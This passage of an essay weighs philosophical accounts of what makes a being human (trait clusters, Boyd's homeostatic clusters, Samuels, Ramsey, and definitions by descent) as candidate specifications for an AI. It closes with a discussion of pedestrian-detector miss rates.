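This still excludes 1.15% of people, or about 95 million out of 8.3 billion. If five are enough, the definition excludes only about 23,000 people, but it also includes nonhumans. Chimpanzees make tools, recognise faces, play, learn customs from one another and look after their young, so they would count as human. A robot that could talk, plan, cook, make tools and recognise faces would count too.

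Lowering the threshold brings so many more people under the definition only because the example assumes that missing traits are scattered at random. In reality, people who lack one trait are more likely to lack others. A newborn lacks nearly all ten, and so do some people with very severe disabilities. In the extreme case, the same 5% of people lack all ten traits, and lowering the threshold brings none of them under the definition.

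| Traits required | People excluded if missing traits are independent | People excluded if the same 5% lack all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 3.3 billion | 415 million |
| Eight | 95 million | 415 million |
| Five | 23,000 | 415 million |

Real populations are somewhere between these two columns, but babies are close to the right-hand one. A three-month-old recognises faces and perhaps plays, which gives her two traits at most, while a chimpanzee has five. Any threshold low enough to include the baby also includes the chimpanzee. About 130 million babies are born every year, so they are not a marginal case.

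The designers of an AI could avoid this by listing traits that babies do have, most obviously DNA. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, point out that biologists now have very reliable genetic methods for identifying an organism's species. A list of several hundred DNA positions, with a generous allowance for mutations, would correctly classify practically everyone alive, including newborns and people with dementia, and would exclude chimpanzees and robots. This is the best version of the trait list, but geneticists can draw it up only if they already know which samples came from people. They would also have to specify that the thing tested is an organism, because a vial of blood contains human DNA too.

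### Hull's objections to statistical definitions

Hull, who rejected cluster definitions, observed that many traits have no single typical value. The distribution of a trait in a species often has several peaks, and the average may match nobody. For example, people have on average about one ovary and one testicle, but most have two of one and none of the other. Blood groups have several common forms and no average form.

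Clusters of traits also shift over time. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had long, low braincases, and that the round shape of today's braincases developed gradually and was reached between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A list of traits that included a round skull would fit people since then better than it fits the first members of the species.

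Hull's remaining objection was that trait data alone can be divided into species in indefinitely many ways. He aimed it at pheneticists, taxonomists who grouped organisms by overall similarity. To measure overall similarity, they had to decide how much each trait should count, and Wilson notes that those weightings are conventional. In 1758 Linnaeus listed the male and female mallard as two species. That is reasonable if plumage counts for a lot, but if bones count for more, the two belong together. Nothing in the measurements shows which weighting is right. Naturalists corrected the mistake by finding out which ducks mate and what hatches from their eggs.

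This last objection is weaker for people alive today than it is for ducks. No living species is close to ours, so almost any weighting of bones, organs or genes separates all humans from all other animals. Weightings fail when they give most weight to speech, reasoning and morality, the traits people usually say make us human, because on those traits a baby is nearer to a chimpanzee than to her parents.

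### Boyd's clusters and what keeps them together

Boyd proposed in 1988 that many kinds in science are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism in the world keeps bringing them together. The name refers to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. The members of such a kind needn't have any property in common, and the kind is still real because the mechanism exists however people choose to classify things.

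Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, who wrote the most detailed defence of the theory for biology, treat *Homo sapiens* as a cluster of this sort. Humans are alike partly because they descend from one founding population and partly because they interbreed. Interbreeding spreads useful new genes between regions and weeds out genes that work badly with the common ones. The resulting genetic similarity makes further interbreeding possible, because two people with very different genes could not have fertile children. Humans also face similar environmental pressures, and their embryos develop in similar ways, which limits how much they can vary.

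Wilson and colleagues illustrate how a cluster account differs from a trait list with an imaginary kind whose members typically have ten properties, labelled a to j. One member has only a, c, e and g, and another has only b, d, f and h, so they share none of the listed properties. Another individual also has four, g, h, i and j, but may not belong to the kind. Counting properties can't explain why, so biologists have to study which mechanisms brought those properties together in each case, and what else an individual lacks because it lacks one of them.

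They also separate basic properties, which cause many of an organism's other features, from surface properties, which are mostly useful for recognising it. Ancestry and the ability to interbreed are basic, while a face or a way of walking is a surface property. This distinction helps with the baby born without most of the cerebrum. She lacks many surface properties and would fall far below the threshold on a simple trait list, but she has a good claim to be human on Boyd's theory because she comes from the same founding population as everyone else and began to develop in the same way as other embryos. Software has almost none of the basic properties, even if it talks well.

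But the theory doesn't specify how many basic properties are enough. Wilson and colleagues think the number depends on the details of each case, and they accept that some cases will have no definite answer. A child with an unusual set of chromosomes who will never be able to have children lacks a typical genotype and the ability to interbreed, the two properties they discuss in most detail. They would surely count her as human because she has the other basic properties, such as her ancestry. Still, an AI applying their theory would have to weigh up her case, and it would need a cut-off from outside the theory.

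### Males, females and soldiers

Lasting differences within a species seem to be a problem for a theory about why its members are alike. Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005) argue in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* that Boyd's followers can't account for these differences because they concentrate on similarities between individuals. Biologists call such differences stable polymorphisms when a species' own biology maintains them. For example, a leafcutter ant colony has a large fertile queen, soldiers with powerful jaws, and tiny workers that tend fungus gardens. Other examples are the differences between caterpillars and butterflies and between women and men.

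Wilson and colleagues call the objection "bizarre" because Boyd and his followers had discussed such cases for years. They reply that members of a species can share conditional properties. For example, every domestic dog, male or female, has the property that *if* it is male, it has testes.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because "If it is male, it has testes" is true of every female dog only because she isn't male, and it is true of every hen for the same reason. To describe dogs in particular, we have to say "if a *dog* is male", which requires already knowing which animals are dogs. Thompson's rule about the cat with three legs had the same limitation.

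Defenders of cluster accounts do better when they point to mechanisms. In humans, a gene on the Y chromosome called SRY normally starts the growth of testes, and embryos of both sexes have nearly all the other genes involved. One shared system of development, passed on by interbreeding, therefore produces two kinds of body. So Boyd's theory can explain the differences between the sexes in much the same way as it explains what they have in common. Ereshefsky and Matthen are right that a description of a species should include its pattern of differences, and defenders of cluster accounts can accept this.

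### Kinds that the theory leaves out or wrongly lets in

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) argue in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd's theory, which they describe as "becoming the received view", neglects many kinds that scientists recognise and accepts others that scientists reject.

Bacteria are an example of this neglect. Microbiologists commonly put two strains in the same species if about 95% of the DNA they share matches letter for letter, without first having to find a mechanism that keeps the strains alike. The great apes without humans are an example of a kind that the theory would wrongly accept. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have long arms, hairy bodies and grasping feet, and common ancestry and similar development help to explain the resemblance. Taxonomists used to put them in a family of their own but have mostly abandoned it. Chimpanzees are more closely related to us than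 to orangutans, so a family defined by ancestry can't include both and leave us out.

Boyd's defenders can answer the complaint about neglected kinds fairly easily, because Wilson and colleagues claim only that *some* natural kinds are clusters of this sort. Brigandt, in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, doubts that philosophers need one theory of what makes a kind natural, and would rather study how scientists use different kinds for different purposes. The theory may also suit some subjects better than others. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that it fits diseases well, because the malfunction in the body is a mechanism that makes certain symptoms, test results and outcomes occur together. Some philosophers who favor cluster accounts would drop the mechanism and require only that the properties reliably occur together. The theory would then cover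 the bacteria.

The apes are a harder case. Taxonomists abandoned their old family because it conflicted with ancestry, even though its members shared traits and there were mechanisms to explain them.

### When similarity and ancestry disagree

Ereshefsky also objects that Boyd's theory doesn't require a species to have a continuous history. Wilson and colleagues agree that it doesn't, but they don't see this as a problem. They say that shared ancestry is one of the properties in the cluster for most species, and that biologists should discover how much it matters in each case. Hull thought ancestry should always take precedence when it conflicts with similarity, whereas Wilson and colleagues give it heavy weight without letting it decide every case.

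The difference matters in unusual cases, such as the atom-for-atom laboratory copy of a person. Hull, Devitt and Thompson would all deny that the copy was human, because it has the wrong history or none. But it has a human genotype, could have children with ordinary people and would live among humans as one of them, so it lacks only the ancestry. On Boyd's theory there is a good case for calling it human, and many people who met it would probably agree. Similarly, each lizard species that may have arisen more than once by hybridisation could be a single species if its members are alike for the same reasons.

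Among people alive today, ancestry and the rest of the cluster almost never conflict in this way, because everyone has human parents, so the disagreement is mostly about imaginary or future beings. For living people, the theory's main difficulty is that someone with the right ancestry could in principle fail to count as human because she lacks too many of the other properties. Defenders could avoid this by making ancestry sufficient, but then the other properties would no longer help decide which living people are human.

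### Samuels: the mechanisms behind typical psychology

Samuels begins with the puzzle of why linguists, psychologists and cognitive scientists talk about human nature all the time when evolutionary biologists rightly think the old idea of a human essence is untenable. Many who talk about human nature study evolution professionally and know the biologists' arguments well.

Samuels (2012), in *Science and Human Nature*, resolves this by distinguishing two kinds of essence. A "taxonomic" essence is something that all and only the members of a kind must have, and it also explains what they are like. A "causal" essence only has to explain what members are like. Some members may lack it, and it needn't determine membership. Samuels accepts that humans have no taxonomic essence but thinks they have a causal one, consisting of the mechanisms that produce the patterns of thought and behaviour typical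 of our species.

This gives him an advantage over Machery's list of common traits. An account of the mechanisms that let children pick out words and rules from the speech around them would explain why children everywhere learn to talk, while the fact that most humans learn to talk does not explain this.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows why it is useful to distinguish a mechanism from its results. Two lines are the same length, but one looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. Samuels notes that the illusion depends a good deal on a person's childhood surroundings, though many people assume it comes from biases that all humans share. In a large comparison published in 1966, American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion at all. The illusion therefore isn't a universal human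 trait, but people everywhere may have a visual system that adjusts to what they see in childhood, and that system would be part of human nature on Samuels's account.

Samuels and Devitt both explain typical features by inner causes, but only Devitt concludes that those causes are part of what makes someone human. Samuels therefore avoids most of the objections to Devitt, but he gives up defining who is human. The mechanisms he describes are those behind the psychology typical of humans, so researchers must know who is human before they can look for them. A baby without a cerebrum has few if any of these mechanisms. Samuels allows for members of a kind who lack its causal essence, so he can call her human, but the mechanisms give him no reason to.

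These mechanisms need not all come from genes. Heyes (2018), in *Human Nature, Natural Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Causal Essentialism*, builds on Samuels's idea to develop an "evolutionary causal essentialist" account, in which cultural evolution helped to shape the mental mechanisms that only humans have. Reading is the clearest case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a specialised reading system to have evolved genetically, yet in literate adults a particular patch of the brain responds strongly to written words. Heyes discusses natural pedagogy, the theory that evolution prepared infants to learn from adults who make eye contact and speak to them directly, and argues that research on it also points to the importance of culture.

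For an AI built to Yudkowsky's plan, mechanisms would be more useful than a list of typical traits. The AI would have to predict what people would want in circumstances nobody has lived in, such as after thinking about a question for a thousand years. A good model of how people form and revise their wishes might settle that, but a survey of what people are like now can't.

### Ramsey: patterns across possible lives

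Ramsey explains his view with hematite, an iron ore. Lumps of hematite can be black, grey or pale orange, and dull or shiny, so listing their visible features doesn't help much in describing the mineral. But any lump will leave a reddish line if scraped across unglazed porcelain, and will melt at around 1,500 degrees. Most lumps are never scraped across porcelain or melted. Ramsey concludes that the nature of hematite includes what *would* happen to it in various circumstances.

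Ramsey's *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World* introduced a cluster account of human nature. Each person could have lived many different lives, and traits in those lives follow patterns. Ramsey calls the pattern across one person's possible lives their individual nature, and he defines human nature as the pattern across all the possible lives of everyone now living. A trait here can be anything from a lifelong body temperature to a single sneeze.

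He includes possible lives because actual ones leave out too much. People lose bone in weightless conditions, and this was already true in 1900, before anyone had been to space. Paul Griffiths, whose view is similar in other ways, describes human nature as the pattern of similarity and difference among actual people.

Ramsey measures each pattern with two numbers. The pervasiveness *p* of an earlier trait A is the proportion of lives in which it occurs, and the robustness *r* of its link to a later trait C is the proportion of those lives in which C also occurs:

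p = P(A), r = P(C | A)

In phenylketonuria, A is lacking a particular enzyme while eating an ordinary diet, C is severe brain damage, *p* is very small and *r* is high. If A is drinking alcohol and C is cancer of the oesophagus, *p* is large and *r* is low. We can usually raise *r* by making A more detailed, for example by counting only heavy drinkers who also smoke, but this lowers *p* because fewer people fit the description.

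On this view, asking whether phenylketonuria is natural is a badly formed question. We should say that it is natural for children who lack the enzyme and eat ordinary food to develop the disease. That statement would be much more useful to a doctor, or an AI giving medical advice, than the fact that most children don't have it.

The proportion *p* of a person's possible lives that include a trait, such as smoking, is less well defined than it looks. A person has infinitely many possible lives, so *p* depends on how much weight each one gets. Cyanide poisoning is rare only if we give most weight to lives like the ones people actually lead. Ramsey also says that *p* can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen person will have the trait. That reading is fine for practical research, but it makes *p* depend again on the actual population, which the appeal to possible lives was meant to go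 beyond.

### Why Ramsey rejects sorting traits

Ramsey's *Trait bin and trait cluster accounts of human nature* contrasts his trait cluster account with what he calls trait bin accounts, which divide human traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. Traditional essentialists do this, and so do Machery and Kronfeldner, although they use different tests. Ramsey thinks no test will work.

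Ramsey's most original argument concerns traits that vary by degree, such as height. If height is measured finely enough, no two people have the same one, so no particular height is typical. If we instead count "between 150 and 200 centimetres" as a trait, most adults have it, and it goes in the bin of traits that make up human nature. Whether a trait qualifies therefore depends on where someone draws the lines. Heights also change with diet and living conditions, and Dutch men have become almost 13% taller since the middle of the nineteenth century. Ramsey would rather record the whole range of heights and how they vary with factors such as diet.

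Machery has replied on learned traits. If most people had learned the song "Gangnam Style", he says, the evolution of the human voice wouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't explain why they had learned that song and not "Call Me Maybe". Ramsey answers that one song might have given our evolved brains more pleasure than the other. That is possible, but he offers no evidence, and Machery's explanation in terms of copying seems sufficient. The argument from height is much harder for Machery to answer, because most of the psychological traits that interest people, such as aggression and generosity, also vary by degree.

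Ramsey writes that belonging to a lineage defines who is human, that his patterns do not "define membership in the species", and that he is therefore not adopting Boyd's view. He also restricts the account to people who exist now, and lets their circumstances vary but not their genes. If he let their genes vary too, he would have to decide which combinations would still make a human. So his definition of human nature, like Machery's and Samuels's, can be applied only by someone who already knows who is human.

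### Does Ramsey's account include too much?

Machery and Kronfeldner both object that an account covering every trait that any human could have is too permissive. Machery points out that if a trait belongs to human nature in Ramsey's sense, we can't infer that a given person probably has it. Nor can we explain a trait by saying that it is due to human nature, since every possible trait is. Kronfeldner says the account "lacks contrastive power". She thinks an all-inclusive human nature amounts to no nature at all, and so to the unlimited freedom that Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir believed in.

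Ramsey replies that his critics still think of human nature as a bin of traits. He grants that a bin containing every trait would be useless, but his account describes how traits are grouped. He compares human nature to the night sky, which is described better by a map showing how all the stars are grouped than by a list of the brightest ones. He also denies that his account implies unlimited freedom, because the patterns show how early events in a life constrain later ones. For example, childhood abuse often leads to depression, and this pattern helps explain why a particular group of abused siblings is depressed.

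He also uses the point about explanation against Machery. If someone took a car apart and labelled its hundred smallest parts "small", it would be odd to say that one of those parts was there because it was small. Similarly, putting a trait on a list of typical traits doesn't explain it.

Ramsey's reply to Kronfeldner succeeds, because "traits follow patterns" is a substantial claim that could have been false. His reply to Machery only partly succeeds. People who ask whether greed is human nature want to know how common and deep-rooted it is, so telling them that it belongs to a pattern won't satisfy them. Ramsey can give them a better answer by using his two numbers. He suggests that traits can be more or less central to human nature, depending on how pervasive and robust the patterns around them are. An answer in degrees seems right for greed. But to give a definite list of the most central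 traits, Ramsey would have to choose a cut-off, just as Machery does.

His evidence from psychology is weaker than his arguments. He looked through articles in *American Psychologist* and found that almost all of them linked one trait to another, such as meditation to stress, and did not try to sort traits into natural and cultural ones. But journals publish new findings, and the fact that most people fear sudden noises isn't new. Psychologists may still take such facts for granted when they design experiments.

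Ramsey also claims as an advantage that his account can't be used to rank people. If human nature is a bin of traits, someone might conclude that people with fewer of them are less human. That fear is reasonable, given how often people have treated the disabled this way. But an account protects against it by separating the question of who is human from the question of what humans are like, and Machery's account does that as well. On his view too, a woman with hardly any of the typical traits is as human as anyone else because of her ancestry.

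## Defining humans by descent

Hull, Machery and Ramsey disagree about whether humans have a nature, but they largely agree that a being is human because of its ancestry. Most philosophers who reject inner essences also hold this view. On this view, a baby who will never talk is human for the same reason that any fruit on the pear branch of Ramsey's grafted tree is a pear.

Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014) call this position "taxonomic relationalism" in *Recent Work on Human Nature*. Its defenders think that an organism's species depends on its relations to other organisms, and that the similarities within a species are mostly a by-product of those relations.

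### Which relation makes someone human

Okasha sorts the species definitions that biologists now favour into those based on interbreeding, on ecology and on ancestry. All of them place an organism in its species by its relation to other organisms or to its surroundings, but they don't work equally well for humans.

Okasha says that he and his readers are *Homo sapiens* because they belong to a stretch of the tree of life that began in Africa some 300,000 years ago and hasn't split since. This definition easily includes people who are difficult cases for other definitions of a species. If a species were a group whose members actually interbreed, the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, would be a species of their own, because they drive visitors away and, as far as anyone knows, have children only with one another. Mayr sometimes also counted populations that could interbreed,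 which would include the islanders. An ecological definition groups organisms that exploit the same resources and habitats, but it is hard to say which resources an Inuit seal hunter shares with an accountant in Singapore.

Okasha thinks ancestry can be an essence. Locke required a real essence to lie inside the thing, but Okasha sees no good reason to keep that requirement if an essence is just whatever is necessary and sufficient for belonging to a kind. He also thinks Kripke and Putnam were partly right about tigers. They expected one hidden feature both to determine which animals are tigers and to cause their stripes, just as the number of protons both determines what counts as gold and causes gold's observable properties. In living things, ancestry determines which kind an animal belongs to, while genes and environment cause traits such as stripes. Darwin had written that common descent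 was "the hidden bond" naturalists were looking for without realising it.

Paul Griffiths (1999) and Joseph LaPorte (2004) call such essences historical. In *Essentialism, History, and Biological Taxa*, Pedroso quotes Griffiths's example of a domestic cat named Lilith. As a domestic cat, she must belong to the stretch of ancestry between the event that started her species and the event that will end it. Nothing outside that stretch could be a domestic cat, however closely it resembled one.

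LaPorte's version grew out of a dispute about mammals. The zoologist Kevin de Queiroz had defined them as the most recent common ancestor of horses and echidnas, together with all its descendants. Ghiselin objected that mammals would have been the same group even if horses had never evolved. Under de Queiroz's definition, a different history could have made the word "mammal" refer to a different group. LaPorte's solution was to name the ancestor "G". Horses and echidnas help us find G, but a mammal is then anything descended from G, whatever happened afterwards.

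Kronfeldner's version is the closest to everyday thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her 2018 book for the claim that the key necessary condition for being human is being produced by humans through sexual reproduction.

Treating the species as a single individual, with organisms as its parts, leads to the same answer. *A Matter of Individuality* (Hull 1978, reprinted in Sober 2006) points out that a heart and a kidney belong to the same body although they look nothing alike. In the same way, parents and children belong to the same species however much they differ.

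### A rule with a starting population

Having human parents is a relational property, so a definition by descent still defines humans by a property. Hull's argument rules out only definitions by intrinsic properties.

"A human is a child of humans" isn't yet a definition, because it uses the word it is meant to define. The sentence is just as true with "horse" in place of "human". An AI given only this rule could tell that membership passes from parent to child, but not which animals are members.

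*Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* explains how a relation can sort organisms without this circularity. Grouping organisms together whenever they descend from the same founding population puts each organism in at most one group. This gives the AI a set of groups but doesn't identify which one is ours.

Mathematicians often define a set by giving some members and a rule for getting the rest. Zero is a natural number, the next number after any natural number is a natural number, and nothing else is. The same method works for humans:

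1. **Base:** every member of population B is human.
2. **Inheritance:** if at least one of an organism's biological parents is human, that organism is human.
3. **Closure:** nothing else is human.

Suppose for now that B is everyone who was alive on 1 January 1900, and take a girl born in Lagos this morning. Her mother was born in 1998, her grandmother in 1970, her great-grandmother in 1944 and her great-great-grandmother in 1919. The woman who gave birth in 1919 was alive in 1900, so she is in B. Applying the inheritance clause five times then shows that the girl is human. Nobody has to examine her, so she would still count as human if she had been born without a cerebrum.

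In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins grew from the eggs and sperm of an ordinary couple, so they are human under the descent rule, and they would be even if he had edited a thousand genes. A definition based on DNA would need a limit on the number of changes.

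The harder question about altered children is what a biological parent is. Laboratories can already assemble long stretches of DNA from chemicals, using a sequence stored on a computer. If someone built a child's chromosomes that way from a couple's sequences, no DNA molecule would have passed from them to her. Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, argues that synthetic genomes belong to the lineage they were modelled on. If that is right, the couple would be her parents, and she would be human.

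A computer emulation of a person would be a program that reproduced the workings of her brain closely enough to think and talk as she did. It would have no biological parents and wouldn't be an organism, so under the rule it isn't human. Supporters of the rule could respond that the emulation is the same person as the woman whose brain it reproduces. She was already human, so the question would then be whether someone can survive as a program, which no theory of descent answers. This matters for Arbital's extrapolation base, which includes people in cryonic storage, because reviving them might mean emulating them.

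Or they could widen the inheritance clause to cover anything copied from a human. In an AI that weighs wishes, that would bring back the problem of someone running enough copies to outvote everybody else. The descent rule excludes both emulations and ordinary chatbots without testing what they can do. Hull allowed that a computer that took the part of a human in society might count as human from some points of view, though it still wouldn't be *Homo sapiens*.

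### Hull's synthetic human

Hull also considered a creature that a scientist makes from scratch, exactly like a human in body and mind. Hull says it would never be part of our species if the scientist destroyed it straight away, but it would become human if it had children with ordinary people, because its genes would then enter the human population. To allow for this, the rule needs another clause admitting anyone who has had a child with a human.

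An organism can therefore change species during its life, as Hull accepted. Oddly, if two such creatures came out of the same laboratory on the same day and only one became a mother, she would be human and her childless sister wouldn't. This is defensible as biology, because a new lineage joins an old one by exchanging genes with it. But it would be a terrible rule for deciding whom an AI should protect, and Hull didn't propose it as one.

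The creature's children are a simpler case, because each has one ordinary human parent. They are human under the inheritance clause as it stands.

The clause requires only one human parent because requiring every parent to be human would cause two problems. A stone has no parents, so in logic "all its parents are human" is true of it, and the stone would count as human. Adding "and it has some parents" would fix that, but the definition would still exclude the child of a human and a Neanderthal if Neanderthals don't count as human.

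Suppose that the base is the *Homo sapiens* population of 100,000 years ago, excluding Neanderthals, and that anyone born later is human only if both parents were. Around 50,000 years ago, some of our ancestors had children with Neanderthals. Under this rule, neither those children nor any of their descendants would be human. People outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and geneticists have found smaller amounts in African populations too, so the rule would exclude practically everyone alive.

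### Why the population needs a name

The 1900 base is circular because it says "everyone", meaning every human, and "human" is the word the designers were supposed to explain. They could try to describe the population without using "human" or any equivalent, but a description in general terms won't work.

Life on a distant planet could, by an enormous coincidence, have gone through exactly the same history as life on Earth. Its inhabitants would look like us, have DNA like ours, and descend from apes that came down from the trees of a continent shaped like Africa. Every general description of our ancestry would also be true of theirs, but they wouldn't be related to us. *What is an individual* has a similar example, in which people on the planet Arcturus V are biologically identical to us but aren't *Homo sapiens*. To exclude such beings, a definition by descent has to refer to particular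 beings, or a particular place, on Earth.

Sarah-Jane Leslie, quoted by Devitt, says that we can't specify what makes something a tiger in "purely qualitative" terms. She says we can give necessary and sufficient conditions if we may refer directly to a particular founding population. A tiger is then anything descended from those animals before any further species split off. Michael Ruse (1987) similarly described *Homo sapiens* as a name for the group descended from certain original organisms. Mohan Matthen referred instead to a single individual, the one somebody pointed to when naming the species.

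Biologists name species in this way. Whoever describes a new species chooses one specimen, and the name stays with the species that specimen belongs to. Hull compares this to baptism. The specimen needn't be typical and can even be malformed, because the name doesn't depend on its traits. In 1959 the botanist William Stearn proposed that the specimen for *Homo sapiens* should be Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who named the species and is buried in Uppsala Cathedral. If we accept his proposal, a human is a member of Linnaeus's species.

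A definition by descent consists of a property and a pointer. The property, having a human parent, is the same for everyone born since the starting date. The pointer picks out the population from which they inherit it. Both are needed because the same rule of descent could define horses if it started from a different population, and the pointer alone doesn't determine whether someone born tomorrow is human.

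The pointer also stops the regress from child to parents to grandparents, because the chain ends at people whom the designers have picked out directly. The designers need to choose these people carefully. A base made only of people with birth certificates would leave out many millions of living people and some of their children.

### Where the branch begins

Everything alive on Earth shares ancestors with Linnaeus, including mushrooms if we go back more than a billion years, so shared ancestry alone doesn't make something human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats ancestry as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to a species. A full definition must also specify where our branch begins.

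Biologists have no agreed way to decide when a species begins. Okasha points out that an account of species as branches has to borrow a test for when a branch has split, such as whether two populations can still interbreed successfully. He puts the start of our species at about 300,000 years ago, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it at about half that.

The choice of starting ancestors makes no difference for people alive now. Whether we start with our ancestors of 20,000 years ago or those of two million years ago, their living descendants include every living human and nothing else, because every other branch that has split from ours since we parted from chimpanzees, more than six million years ago, has died out. The choice affects only which of the dead count as human. Neanderthals, for example, descend from our ancestors of two million years ago but not from those of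 20,000 years ago.

Descent of this kind has to pass from one organism to another, not just from cell to cell. Researchers still grow cells descended by division from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951. In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classing these cells as a new species, though few colleagues adopted the idea. No plausible rule counts the cells as people, so "biological parent" has to mean a parent of a whole organism.

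### When a species is splitting

While a species is dividing in two, there may be no fact about which side some of its members are on. Darwin's theory makes such periods inevitable, and our ancestors went through them. But Hull wrote in 1986 that the boundaries of the human species were at present "extremely sharp", and he was right. The other human species are extinct, and there is no confirmed case of a hybrid between humans and any other living animal. In 1927 the Soviet biologist Ilya Ivanov inseminated three chimpanzees with human sperm in what is now Guinea, but none became pregnant.

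A stranger difficulty comes from taxonomists who follow Willi Hennig, the founder of cladism, in holding that a species ends whenever it splits. Okasha imagines that 200,000 years ago a few people became stranded on an island and evolved into a new species, while our ancestors carried on unchanged. By Hennig's convention, *Homo sapiens* would have ended at the split, and nobody alive today would belong to it. Whether you were *Homo sapiens* would therefore depend on events on an island that made no difference to you or your ancestors.

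This is a good reason to reject the convention, and many biologists do. Hull argues that when a small group breaks away, the original species can continue to exist, since it has lost few members and its organisation is intact. An AI's designers could also avoid the problem by using the recursive rule, which doesn't specify when a species ends. The rule leaves open whether our remote descendants should count, but it gives a definite answer for everyone born since 1900.

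Devitt thinks a definition of "human" needs something internal as well as descent. He would object that under a rule based on descent alone, a human couple's child would be human whatever mutations it had, though most people would regard that as a strength of the rule.

### How much ancestry explains

Kronfeldner and colleagues point out that ancestry doesn't explain what humans are like. Humans are related by descent, but zebras are too, so that relation can't explain why humans talk and zebras don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that descent is at most a "conduit" for explanations, since the explanation lies in our ancestors' features.

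In a passage that Devitt quotes, Griffiths describes heredity as a kind of inertia that keeps organisms much as their ancestors were until selection changes them. If we know an animal's ancestry, we can therefore make good predictions about its body and behaviour, including traits nobody has yet checked. LaPorte likewise holds that being a polar bear explains why an animal has such dense fur and swims so far in search of ice.

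Both sides are partly right. If an AI learns that a newborn has human parents, it can predict that she will probably learn to talk, but only because it also knows that earlier children of humans did. Her ancestry links her to those children, but the AI couldn't learn that humans have language from a list of her ancestors' names and birth dates going back to 1900.

Griffiths has also tried to combine both jobs in one account. On this wider view, human nature is everything that keeps human development on course, including the surroundings children grow up in, and it is tied to a particular line of descent. Kronfeldner and colleagues doubt that such a broad notion would help scientists describe or explain anything in particular. The notion would help an AI even less, because no one could write down everything that shapes human development.

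Ancestry explains very little, but this is an advantage when deciding who is human, because a rule about parents can't exclude anyone for lacking the typical traits.

### Pedroso's objection

Griffiths and LaPorte supported their view with cladism, the most influential school of biological classification, which groups species by how recently they shared an ancestor. They argued that if biologists define groups by ancestry, then ancestry is essential to those groups, but Pedroso thinks this doesn't follow.

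He points out that one influential group, the pattern cladists, define groups by the characters of organisms and not by genealogy. The rest, called process cladists, do rely on genealogy. Cladists compare species for newly evolved features that some of them share, such as a change in a DNA sequence. A shared new feature is evidence that those species have an ancestor that the others don't. The result is a tree that shows which species belong together. Each fork stands for a hypothetical ancestor, but the analysis doesn't identify any actual species as that ancestor, so cladists never pick out what LaPorte calls "G".

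This is a strong objection to the argument from cladism, but the argument's conclusion could still be true. The objection is also weaker against a definition of humans than against a definition of mammals. Nobody can identify the ancestor of all mammals, which lived more than 150 million years ago, but people alive in 1900 left graves, letters and photographs.

Cladists' trees also poorly represent what happens within a species. LaPorte noted that a species, unlike a cladist's group, needn't include all its descendants. Family history isn't shaped like a tree either, because every child has two parents and separated lines keep rejoining. After a few dozen generations, almost any two people are related many times over. So if a rule starts from a population, a mistake about one ancestor hardly ever matters. If the designers accidentally left one woman of 1900 out of the base, almost all her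 descendants would still be human through other ancestors.

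## Whether a definition that fits the humans alive today is enough

An engineer might accept every argument against defining traits and still doubt that they matter in practice. Hull denied that any trait is necessary for being human, but he granted that our species is fairly isolated at present and that some combination of traits might distinguish all humans from everything else. A test that is right about all 8.3 billion people alive today seems to be all an AI could need.

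She can support this with numbers. Suppose her test reads 300 of the positions where sampled people and sampled chimpanzees always have different DNA letters, and accepts any organism with the human letter at 280 or more of them. With about 60 new mutations among a child's three billion positions, the chance that one of them lands on the 300 is about

300 × 60 / 3,000,000,000 = 0.000006

or one in 170,000. New mutations would give about 780 of the babies born each year a single mismatch, and only about one baby in 55 billion would have two. People also inherit rare letters from their parents, but those are uncommon at positions where thousands of people have all matched. A child would need 21 mismatches to fail, which would practically never happen.

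Because the test allows exceptions, the baby in the imaginary valley would also pass it. The test would be good enough for an AI that only had to list the people alive on one particular day.

A test that fits the humans alive today still wouldn't define "human", because it would only detect evidence of membership, like the shape and taste of the fruit on Ramsey's grafted tree. As long as the evidence and the membership go together, nobody needs to ask which of them a system is tracking. But unusual individuals can have one without the other, and the mismatch becomes much greater when somebody has a reason to make things that pass the test.

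### Who the detectors miss

Self-driving cars already have to judge whether a person is in front of them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detection programs on street scenes from 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. The programs were more likely to miss people with their legs together or their arms straight. They also did worse on people seen from the side, who are usually the ones crossing in front of the car.

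Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which detectors overlooked children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a detector for young pedestrians, attributes this partly to training data, because standard collections of street images don't label people's ages and often include few children. Children are also small, and parked cars hide them easily.

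How many people a detection program misses depends heavily on how confident it has to be before a detection counts. The best program in the comparison missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every guess counted and 10.8% when only guesses with a confidence score of at least 0.75 counted. Another program's miss rate rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. Somebody has to choose that cut-off, just as somebody has to choose how many typical traits on a list are enough to count as human.

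Finding people in photographs is much harder than reading DNA, so these figures don't predict how often a genetic test would fail. The researchers can tell when a program has missed someone because the pedestrians are marked independently of the program. The miss rate is the share of marked pedestrians that the program fails to find. If a carmaker defined a pedestrian as whatever its detector reports, the miss rate would be zero, and on paper children would be as safe as adults. An AI that defined "human" by a genetic test would make the same mistake, because anyone who failed the test would not count as a human it had missed.

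### Tiny smiling faces

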